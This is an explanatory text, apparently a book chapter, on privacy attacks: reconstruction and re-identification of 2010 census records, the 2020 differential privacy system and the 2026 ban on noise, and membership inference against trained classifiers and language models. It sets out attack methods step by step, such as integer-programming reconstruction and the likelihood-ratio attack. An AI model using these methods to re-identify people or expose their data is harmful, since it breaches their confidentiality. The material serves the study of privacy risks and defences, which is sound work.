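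The Census Bureau protected the 2010 tables in two ways. Before compiling them, it swapped some households with similar ones in other places, so the figures for a block might include a family that lived elsewhere. It then published only totals. The Bureau did not trust swapping alone to protect individual records, so when it released some records from the swapped file, it limited them to a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It set no such limits on the tables because it assumed that totals would hide individuals.

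### Solving for the people in a block

The attack used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Those 34 sets contain 5.0 billion independent numbers for inhabited areas, or about 16 per person. They cover block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (whether someone is Hispanic).

One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Together, the three tables give his whole record, which no single table contains.

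In larger blocks, the unknowns are how many residents there are of each possible type, such as non-Hispanic Black women aged 30 to 34. Every published figure is a sum of some of these unknowns, so each figure gives an equation. Dinur and Nissim's attacker had to allow for an error in each reply, but the census tables were exact totals of the swapped file. Abowd and colleagues could therefore require every equation to hold exactly and every unknown to be a whole number. They solved the equations with commercial integer-programming software, which stopped at the first solution it found for each area.

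The reconstruction relied heavily on two tables. One gave the number of men and women in each block in 23 age ranges, and the other gave the number of young people by single year of age. Together they gave the exact number of men and women in 38 age bands, so the attacker began with the right number of records, each with the correct sex and age band. The attacker then had to infer only race and ethnicity, which had 126 possible combinations.

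In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables show twelve Black residents, four white residents and no Hispanic residents. A table of white residents by sex and age lists a man aged 67 to 69, a woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Everyone else must be Black, including the other two of the block's three women aged 55 to 59, and only one set of 16 records fits the tables.

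A solution may not be the right one, since other sets of records might fit the same tables. The Bureau's researchers therefore solved a second problem for each block, to find the largest number of records in which two reconstructions that fit the tables could differ. If that number is zero, only one reconstruction is possible, and it must match the Bureau's file. This was the case in 70% of inhabited blocks. Most of these blocks were small, so together they held only 97 million people, or 31% of the population. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong, with age measured in bands.

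Anyone can repeat this calculation from public data, so an attacker knows which blocks they have solved. An attacker would solve more blocks with more tables. When the researchers left out two of the tables on race, the number of people in fully solved blocks fell by 14.3 million.

### Attaching names

The reconstructed records have no names, so to add them the attacker needs a list of names with addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each person on the list, the attacker looks for a reconstructed record in the same block with the same sex and age, and takes the race and ethnicity from that record. Abowd and colleagues tried two lists. One combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. The other came from the census itself and represented the information that a very well-informed attacker might have. They then checked the inferences against people's actual census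 answers, as they were before any swapping.

They compared the attack with two ways of guessing race and ethnicity. One assigns everyone the most common combination in their block, and the other picks a combination at random, in proportion to how common it is in the block. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it matched.

| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | Most exposed group, accurate list |
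|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 41% | 78% | 95% |
| Guess the block's majority | 46% | 77% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 40% | 66% | 20% |
| Unswapped census records | 49% | 86% | 100% |

For the population as a whole, the attack is no better than guessing the majority. Using the commercial list, it was correct for 68.5 million people, while the majority guess was correct for 76.3 million. Many American blocks are so uniform that an attacker can usually infer a resident's race from the neighbours, which is not a breach by the baseline standard.

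The last column covers anyone who differs from their block's majority, is the only person there of their sex and age band, and lives in a fully solved block. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident, who is also the only woman in her thirties. An attacker who guessed the majority race would get hers wrong. If she had not filled in the census form, the reconstruction would contain no record of a woman in her thirties to match her with. So if the attacker correctly infers her race from such a record, the information came from her own answers.

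This group contained 3.36 million people. With the accurate list, the attack found a matching record for 2.42 million of them, and 2.30 million of those matches (95%) were correct. Swapping protected most of the other 0.94 million, because the swapped file had nobody of their sex and age band in their block.

The 95% figure describes people who really do differ from their neighbours. An attacker doesn't know beforehand who they are, so the figure is not quite the confidence an attacker could have in a particular match. With the commercial list, the attack was also right 95% of the time in this group, but that figure counts only people whom the list placed in the correct block. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band, and a buyer could not have told which ones. A landlord, a local authority or a company with current customer addresses would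 have data closer to the accurate list. Abowd and colleagues note that better outside data existed by 2020.

### Ranking the uncertain records

For the 30% of blocks with several possible reconstructions, an attacker can still work out which records are likely to be real. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, 2023) shows how. A program starts with random records and adjusts them until their totals come close to the published ones. It repeats this many times from different starting points and ranks each record by how often it appears in the results. A record that appears in nearly every run is probably needed to match the published totals closely.

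A record can also rank highly because it describes a common type of person, so they compared their rankings with guesses based on data from the same population. The attack did considerably better than the guesses. They tested the attack on data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey, and on a public stand-in for the confidential 2010 records. Unlike the Bureau's second calculation, the ranking does not prove that any record is correct, but an attacker may not need proof to choose whom to target.

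### The critics and the replies

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they filled blocks with invented residents of random age and sex. About 53% had the same age and sex as a real resident of the same block. When they also gave each invented resident their block's majority race and ethnicity, about 41% matched a real resident on all four characteristics. The Bureau's reconstruction had matched about 46%, so most of its apparent success could have been due to chance. Paul Francis, one of Diffix's designers, made a similar criticism.

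Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation inflates the rate by letting several invented people match the same real one, whereas their own method uses each record only once. But their results also show that guessing the majority does as well as the attack nationally, so Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the national totals did not demonstrate a breach. However, Ruggles and Van Riper's argument doesn't explain the attack's 95% success rate among people for whom the majority guess almost always fails.

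Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, each assigning different identities to the records. He concluded that the Bureau could not use just one of them to claim that it had re-identified 179 million people, an earlier estimate. The objection is good where exact ages matter, because the block tables put most adults into age ranges. Only 47% of the reconstructed records matched the real answers on exact age, compared with 92% on age band. The objection fails for the 97 million people in fully solved blocks, where the Bureau showed that only one reconstruction exists if age is in bands.

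By 2024, critics including Ruggles also stressed that the attack recovers only data the Bureau had already swapped. Even an attacker who is certain of what the swapped file contains cannot be certain what a particular resident answered. This creates little doubt for most people, because 96.4% of the records in the swapped file match the original answers. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau swapped more heavily, only 74% match, so a person there can plausibly deny that a record is theirs. The 95% success rate already accounts for swapping, because the researchers checked it against the original answers.

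Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) that recovering a record is not the same as learning whose it is. They warned that measuring the risk of re-identification by the quality of a reconstruction exaggerates it. They also argued that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than its choice of method.

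The distinction is sound, and it makes the name-matching experiment more important than the 97 million figure. An outsider also has no confidential file to check the matches against. Abowd and colleagues answer that a small survey could estimate how often the matches are right, and that the Bureau has now published the success rates.

Some people will not mind if others learn their race, especially from a census that is over a decade old. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration. Other 2010 tables cover details that people may care more about, such as whether a couple is of the same sex or a child is adopted. The researchers did not reconstruct those tables, so any estimate of that risk is an extrapolation.

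### The noise in the 2020 census

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a differentially private system called TopDown. It adds noise, drawn from a whole-number version of the bell curve, to counts at every level from the country down through states and counties to blocks. Then, starting from the top, it replaces the noisy counts with non-negative whole numbers that stay close to them and add up correctly from one level to the next. The Bureau kept a few totals exact: the population of each state and, for each block, the number of homes and the number of facilities of each type, such as prisons and student halls. The differential privacy guarantee does not cover what someone could learn from these exact totals.

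The first detailed release contained the data that states use to redraw voting districts. Its total ε was 19.61, with 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, and its δ was one in ten billion. An ε of 17.14 allows one person's data to make an outcome 28 million times as likely, so on its own it guarantees almost no privacy. But these figures overstate the risk, as they did for the state-level tables that Kulynych and colleagues analysed. For bell-curve noise of this size, the full trade-off curve limits the best possible membership test to about 87% accuracy when membership and non-membership are equally likely. This limit is real but weak, and later tables from the same census used up more of the privacy budget.

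Because the formal guarantee is so weak, the case for the system rests partly on tests. The Bureau ran the 2010 records through the 2020 system, using the settings for the later, more detailed tables, and repeated the attack. It did the same with two other versions of swapping, which moved 5% and 50% of all homes. The last two columns cover the same 3.36 million exposed people as before, again using the accurate list.

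| Protection of the 2010 records | Reconstructed records that agree with the real answers | Exposed people matched | Inferences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables as published in 2010 | 92% | 2.42 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91% | 3.19 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 63% | 2.01 million | 78% |
| 2020 system | 37% | 0.67 million | 22% |

Against the 2020 system, the attack was hardly better than guessing in proportion to the block's mix of residents. Swapping 5% of homes protected people less than the swapping used in 2010, because the experiment did not concentrate swaps on small blocks. With half of all homes swapped, the attacker was still right about three times in four, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system.

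The Bureau also tested the suppression rules it had used in 1980, which withheld some figures from publication. These rules would have removed up to 88% of the block-level tables needed for redistricting, and states could not have drawn districts of equal population from what remained. The rules also left in figures from which a reader could recalculate the missing ones, so they did not guarantee protection against reconstruction.

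However, the test of the 2020 system used an attack that was designed for exact tables and accepts the first solution that fits. An attacker who modelled the noise might do better, and the privacy guarantee at an ε of 17 is far too weak to rule that out.

The noise that defeats the attack also makes the figures for single blocks unreliable. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the reconstructed records agreed with the real ones, compared with 76% in blocks of at least 1,000. The Bureau warned users that some blocks would appear to contain children but no adults, and advised them to combine blocks. Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2021) found that a test version of the noise system tended to undercount racially mixed precincts, and that they could still predict people's race well from its output. Abowd and colleagues answer that these predictions were statistical inferences of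 the kind that differential privacy is not meant to stop.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to block the use of differential privacy in the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported it, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). A district court rejected the state's request. *Assessing the 2020 Census*, a 2023 review by a National Academies panel, criticized the loss of accuracy for small areas and the delays that came with the new system. The Bureau had released the main detailed tables from the 2010 census in the summer of 2011, but their 2020 equivalents did not appear until May 2023, partly because of the pandemic.

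### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), order DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both part of the department, from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product they publish. The preferred method is now coarsening, which means rounding figures, combining groups or giving ranges. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort.

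The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to a dataset and does not mention swapping. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that the Bureau's disclosure review board ruled in July that swapping counts as noise. The ban therefore covers the method used in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses as well as the one used in 2020. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), published in August, adds synthetic data to the banned methods.

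The department says its primary objective is accuracy. A spokesperson told NPR that preferring coarsening would help maintain public confidence in the data (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). At a statisticians' conference on 2 August, Bureau leaders said that noise changes published figures in ways that are hard to explain to users. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that these officials offered anecdotes but no research to support the rationale. The argument has some force. If the count for a village was 53, a published range of 50 to 59 is vague but true, whereas a published figure of 57 is wrong, and few readers will look up how much noise it contains.

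Opponents reply that a ban on noise does not remove the conflict between detail and confidentiality. Five professional and data organisations wrote in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that it would mean less privacy, less usable data, or both. Dwork and many co-signing researchers reached the same conclusion in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), and Desfontaines also argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the trade-offs remain. APDU, an association of public data users, says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that even critics of the 2020 method have serious concerns about the order. It adds that older methods such as rounding often give less accurate results than modern ones.

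Some objections concern who made the decision. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) criticises the order for taking effect at once, without public comment, and for overriding the agencies' technical expertise. At the August session, several speakers accepted that the department could put accuracy first but said that the agencies' experts should choose the method. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* makes the same distinction between policy and technique. It also warns that a policy can require more of a method than the method can deliver, a warning that applies equally to the 2020 system and the ban.

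The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027 to show how it might protect the 2030 census. It will phase in the new methods for the American Community Survey by 2029. Research papers and conference talks by its staff may still use noise if they carry a disclaimer. Officials said at the August session that they were not discontinuing any data products (Hart, 2026, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*). They also conceded that the order would make it impossible to publish some data (Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*). These statements are consistent if the Bureau keeps the same products but publishes less data in them.

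On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was still determining when it could publish the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, because it had to find methods that complied with the order. A month later more than 100 organisations asked the commerce secretary to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026).

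The largest losses may be in the redistricting data. The Bureau last published these data without noise in 1980, when they had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd, who has retired from the Bureau, told NPR that coarsening would reduce the detail drastically and that most mapmakers would probably find the result unusable.

The dispute now extends to which questions the census should ask. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked planning documents cited the order as the reason for dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census, a reason they regard as a pretext. On 10 September the government proposed a rule that would remove the questions on race and ethnicity and exclude unauthorised immigrants from the count, according to the Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026).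 The Census Project's *The Latest* reports that the proposal drew nearly 150,000 public comments and that six former Bureau directors opposed it.

### Reconstruction from rounded and grouped tables

George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in August that the law still prohibits publishing information that would allow re-identification, including through reconstruction. Whether coarsened tables can meet that standard depends on how much detail the Bureau removes.

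The theorems of Dinur and Nissim assume a limit on the size of the errors but do not require them to be random, so they also apply to rounding. Rounding to the nearest 10 changes a count by at most 5. In a block of 50 people, that is not far below √50, or about 7, so rounding would hide a good deal. For an area of 4,000 people, √4,000 is about 63, so the same rounding would offer little protection if the Bureau published enough overlapping counts.

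An attacker can adapt the Bureau's method to rounded tables by replacing each equation with a range. Suppose a table for one block rounds every figure to the nearest 5 and gives 10 men, 10 women and 25 people in total. The block must then have 8 to 12 men, 8 to 12 women and 23 to 27 people. The figures for men and women leave 25 possible combinations, but only three of these add up to at least 23: 12 of each, 12 men and 11 women, or 11 men and 12 women. Further tables could settle which one is right. The attacker can still calculate how far any two solutions differ, and so identify the blocks they have solved with certainty.

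Grouping works differently, because it removes equations. If the Bureau published race and age only for areas of 100,000 people, the block-by-block attack would have no block-level tables of race and age to use. This supports Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's view that the size of the area matters most. But the 2010 block tables already grouped most adults into age ranges, and combining two tables with different ranges gave finer ranges than either had alone. Grouping therefore has to be consistent across every table, including any the Bureau adds later.

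The order also removes the protection that swapping gave in 2010. If the Bureau published the same 34 sets of tables from unswapped records, the reconstruction would recover people's real answers. In a block with only one solution, the attacker would know for certain what each record contained, and nobody could claim that a record had been swapped in from another household.

According to Jarosz and colleagues, two random methods remain legal: random subsampling and probabilistic rounding. A subsample protects the people it leaves out but not those it includes. Probabilistic rounding to multiples of 5 turns a count of 9 into 10 with probability 0.8 and into 5 with probability 0.2, while a count of 10 always stays at 10. Anyone who sees a 5 therefore knows that the true count was not 10. In differential privacy terms, δ is at least 0.2 for a single count, which is far too large for a meaningful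 guarantee.

Rounding can also be less accurate than noise when users add figures together. Suppose each of 100 blocks has three residents from a small ethnic group. Rounding to the nearest 10 would turn every block's count into zero, so the counts would add up to zero instead of 300. With independent noise of 3 per block, the sum would typically be within about 30 of the true total, as long as the Bureau didn't change negative counts to zero. The Bureau could correct the rounded sum by publishing a separate total for the whole area, but each such total gives an attacker another constraint.

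## Membership inference against trained models

In a census table, each person adds exactly one to every count that covers them. A person's effect on a trained model is harder to trace, because training spreads it over thousands or billions of parameters. But training also makes a model more accurate on the records it uses, so an attacker who has someone's record can check whether the model is unusually accurate on it, which suggests that the record was in the training data.

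### How training gives members away

Suppose the town's clinic trains a model on its 1,000 patients to predict who will spend more than a week in hospital, and puts the model online. A relative of Anna's knows her age, her general health and that she once spent ten days in hospital. The relative wants to find out whether Anna was a patient of this clinic and enters her details. The model outputs a 30% probability of a long stay.

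Researchers measure a model's error on a record by the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 30% gives a loss of 1.2. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss on the training records, so these usually end up with lower losses than records outside the training set.

The gap is widest when a model overfits, doing much better on its training data than on new data. Carlini and colleagues attacked an image classifier that was right about all of its training pictures but only 60% of new ones. Guessing "member" whenever the classifier was right would flag every member and 60% of the non-members, for an accuracy of 70%. Yeom and colleagues showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that overfitting is sufficient to make a model vulnerable to membership inference.

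Membership inference can also work against a model that does well on new data, because the model may still have memorised its rare cases. Anna is 25 and otherwise healthy, and few such patients stay in hospital for long. A model trained without her record might give her long stay a probability of 5%, for a loss of 3.0. A flexible model trained with her record might raise this to 37%, for a loss of 1.0. Bert is 80 and has a weak heart, as do many of the other patients. The model gives his long stay a probability of about 92% whether or not it was trained on his record. Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that some memorisation may be necessary for the best accuracy, in which case better training would not remove the problem.

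### Shadow models and loss thresholds

The attacker needs to know how the model would treat Anna's record if the record had been in the training data and if it had not. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati et al., 2016) solved this with shadow models, which imitate the target model but are trained on data the attacker chose. The attacker runs records through the shadow models, labels each output "in" or "out" according to whether the record was in that shadow model's training data, and trains a second model to tell the two apart. The second model then classifies the target's output on Anna's record.

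An attacker who has no records similar to the target model's training data can generate some to train shadow models. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few fields at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the target model's confidence. The resulting records resemble those on which the target model performs well.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's online services, without knowing which algorithms the services used. For models trained on 10,000 customers' purchases, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's. Using made-up records to build the attack gave 90% accuracy against Google's. Accuracy was over 70% for a model trained on Texas hospital stays.

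These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. Figures compiled by Jebreel and colleagues imply that the attack on the hospital model caught 86% of members but flagged 39% of non-members. If only one candidate in ten were a member, about 20% of the people flagged would be members.

Yeom and colleagues proposed a method that takes much less computation because it needs no shadow models. It flags a record if the target model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. In Carlini and colleagues' example with 25,000 training pictures, this attack did slightly worse than chance where it was most confident of membership. A low loss can mean that the model trained on the record, or only that the record is easy to predict. A single threshold for everyone therefore flags Bert and many people like him who never visited the clinic, and misses Anna.

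### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) compares the target's loss on Anna only with other models' losses on Anna. It has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of similar records, add Anna's, and train many shadow models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models will have trained on her record.
2. Compute every shadow model's loss on her record.
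3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. Compute the target model's loss on her record, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. Flag her as a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

With eight shadow models, the invented losses for Anna and Bert might be as follows.

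| | Shadow models trained on the record | Shadow models not trained on it | Target model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.55, 0.80, 1.20, 1.45 | 2.50, 2.65, 3.35, 3.50 | 1.20 | about 700 |
| Bert | 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Bert's loss is much lower than Anna's, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the model trained on his record, because models have similar losses on it either way. Anna's loss of 1.20 is typical of models that trained on her record. Models that did not train on it have a mean loss of 3.0 on her record, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about one in 6,000 of them would have a loss this low. The attacker can therefore conclude that the model trained on Anna's record, with little risk of a false positive.

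Eight models are too few to estimate the curves reliably, and published versions of the attack use between 32 and 256. The attacker can reuse the same models for everyone in the pool, since each person's record is in a random half of the training sets. The attack also rescales the models' confidence so that a bell curve fits it better. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the target's record and checks whether the real model's loss on that record would be unusual among their losses.

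By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most members for any given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal test because it uses the loss rather than the whole model. It still caught ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates. On a classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, it identified 2.2% of them, or about 550, at a false positive rate of 0.001%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 25,000 pictures left out of training.

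Carlini and colleagues give another reason to judge attacks at very low false positive rates. Extraction attacks use membership inference to pick out real training data from many candidates. Missing a member does such an attack little harm, but each false positive adds a useless candidate.

### Language models and misleading tests

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so an attacker can compute the average loss over a document. Many papers summarise an attack on such models by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

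Duan and colleagues tested five standard attacks in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and their training data were public, so the researchers knew which texts were members. In most tests the AUC was close to 0.5. One reason is that developers train language models on enormous collections of text and typically use each text about once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Another is that members and non-members are not clearly distinct. For example, a news story that was not in the training data may share whole sentences with one that was.

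Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, counted more than ten new attacks on language models within a few months, and criticised how researchers tested them. Many tests used texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and newer texts as non-members, so a program could sort many Wikipedia articles correctly just by looking for mentions of recent events. Das and colleagues built simple classifiers that never consulted the language model, and on several published test sets these did better than the reported attacks. The high scores therefore didn't show that the attacks had detected membership, since differences in date or topic could produce them.

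### Four thousand reference models

The near-chance results could mean that language models leak little or that the attacks were weak. Most of the attacks were run without training shadow models (also called reference models), because training them takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on a public collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. They assigned texts to the training sets at random, so an attack could not identify members by date or topic.

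For models trained once on the amount of text usually recommended for their size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. This was clearly better than chance, but larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. In a preliminary test, doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so using more reference models would probably not have helped much.

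Repeating training data had a larger effect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the text, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Texts used late in training were also easier to detect than those used early.

Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the attack classified a given text consistently. They trained 127 models on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data, and attacked each one. The overall AUC stayed close to 0.75. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, and it identified each of these texts as a member in only about half of the models. The researchers conclude that for such texts the attack provides no reliable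 knowledge about membership, even when it is right.

That conclusion is too strong when the attack flags a text. The attack flags a member with a coin-flip verdict half the time and the average non-member 2% of the time, so a flag is 25 times as likely for the member. Only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts. The instability mainly means that a text's owner learns very little when the attack does not flag the text, and that chance largely decides which members an attacker can find.

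### One document and a dozen

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single document on OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter language model that the Allen Institute for AI released along with its training data and their order. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, which followed 4 trillion earlier tokens, but replaced a small part of the data with documents from 7,814 matched pairs. A coin flip decided which document from each pair went in. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, served as an almost perfect reference that no real attacker would have.

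Their main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not been trained on before. It was then trained once on one document from each pair. On average, this raised the probability of each token by about 2% relative to the other document in the pair. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, but it varied so much between documents that an attack with one threshold for all of them caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, 17% of the flagged documents would be members if 5% of the candidates were, and fewer than 1% would be if 0.2% of the candidates were.

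A score that accounts for each document's variability raised the share of training documents caught to 8.8%. Attacks without a reference model never caught more than 1.6%, barely above the 1% that random flagging would catch.

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the basic attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. For papers, the detection rate rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The figures for two, four and eight exposures are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs.

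Pooling documents helped even more. Averaging the same weak signals over 13 matched pairs detects training on the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues likewise accept that many earlier successes came from flawed tests, but argue that membership inference works on language models when the tester combines many documents.

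### Fine-tuned and closed models

Companies often adapt a general language model by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of documents, such as customer emails or medical notes. These documents may be more sensitive than web pages, and it may be easier to detect that they were used in training, because the dataset is small and the developer may train on it several times. If the original model is public, the attacker can also use it as a reference model that was not trained on these documents. SAFR AI's *Pandora's White-Box* reports a simple attack that achieves near-perfect accuracy on fine-tuned models.

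*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) introduced an attack that reached an AUC of 0.72 in one test, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for most competing attacks. In that test, it still caught only about 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that the signal of membership is strongest at the tokens a model predicts wrongly. Its attack exploits this and runs each text through a model only twice, whereas an earlier method took about 42 runs.

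Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions does not remove the traces of its earlier training. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the institute's full process for turning OLMo 2 into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect remained.

Much less is known about the largest commercial models. Researchers have tried attacks on some of them, including GPT-4o in *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026). But when a company keeps its original training data secret, outsiders cannot be sure which texts are members, so they cannot properly measure an attack's error rates. The controlled experiments only cover models of up to about a billion parameters. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the amount of data stayed the same, but developers usually increase model size and data together.

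### Whether the threat is real

Jebreel and colleagues argue that membership inference is a weak threat to ordinary predictive models. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They set four conditions for a realistic attack, in addition to requiring that membership would reveal something sensitive.

| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
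|---|---|---|
| Not overfitted | Accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive | Accuracy within 5% of the best published model | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| Reliable | Precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members | 16 of 61 |
| Affordable | At most one extra model to train, with a fairly simple test | 5 of 13 attacks |

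No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. One attack on a classifier of handwritten digits met the first three, but it required 50 extra models and identified only one member. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that developers should not give up accuracy to defend against membership inference unless their data meet strict conditions for disclosure. Even then, they prefer measures against overfitting and targeted changes to the data over differential privacy. They also suggest that regulators could relax their requirements.

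The review makes a good case that published attack results exaggerate the danger to large, well-trained classifiers. Researchers often worsen overfitting by training the target on only half of a public dataset and keeping the rest for the attack. Jebreel and colleagues also cite work in which LiRA became far less effective when the target's developer took standard steps against overfitting and the attacker had to set the threshold using shadow models alone. The records it flagged also changed from one training run to the next. But the clinic publishes only one model, so this variation does little to protect the people whom that model exposes.

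An attack can also fail the review's conditions and still work. In the review's figures, LiRA identified 33% of the members of the Texas hospital dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If 10% of candidates were members, its precision would be 97%, which meets the reliability condition. At the same rates, its precision would be 89% for the invented clinic, where 2.5% of adults are patients. The review couldn't assess whether the Texas model was overfitted because the original paper had not reported the necessary accuracies.

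The condition on computation is the hardest to defend. Any attack that trains two or more extra models counts as computationally demanding, on the grounds that the attacker's effort would then rival the developer's. Training extra models is a serious obstacle if the target is a large language model, but a simple model of 1,000 patients may take seconds to train, and an attacker could train 256 of them on a laptop. A small clinic is also more likely than a large technology company to publish an overfitted model, so excluding overfitted models leaves out some of the people most at risk. The review covers only classifiers and leaves language models and image generators to future work.

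### Proving that a model trained on a text

Developers keep the training data of many leading models secret, so a writer or publisher may have no direct way to show that a model trained on a particular book. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* suggests that membership inference, which tests the model itself, could help settle such copyright disputes.

One argument against using membership tests as evidence is that a high score cannot prove that a model was trained on a particular book, however well the test does on average. An author would have to show that the score would be very unlikely if the developer had *not* used her book. That requires knowing what score the book would get from a model trained on the same data without it, and she can't train such a model because the data is secret. She has to compare her book with other texts that the model did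 not see, and any difference in date, style or subject may explain the result.

Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also raised the probability it assigned to other scientific papers that were not in its training data. This increase was larger than the additional increase from including a particular paper in training. When they compared 13 papers outside the training data with StackExchange posts that were also outside it, the membership inference test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the difference between the two kinds of text does not average out.

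A close reference model solves part of the problem. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with an almost perfect reference, 14 with one trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the publicly released model from before the final training stage. An outsider who suspects that a closed model was trained on particular data usually has none of these references.

Owners can avoid this objection if they prepare before the developer collects the data. Suppose a publisher writes two equally good versions of each of 20 articles, flips a coin to decide which version to put online, and keeps the other secret. If the developer never used the articles, each published version has an even chance of scoring higher than the secret one, whatever the model or the test. The chance that at least 17 of the 20 do so is about one in 800. For a single text, the publisher could insert a random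 ten-digit number and check whether the model gives it a higher probability than a million other random numbers, although the number might have to appear many times before the model learns it. Neither method helps with a book already in print.

Failing to detect a text doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the basic attack missed 96% of the documents that had been inserted into the training data once, at a 1% false positive rate. An owner has much better evidence if the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage word for word, because coincidence is very unlikely to explain the match.

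## Recovering training data from models and synthetic data

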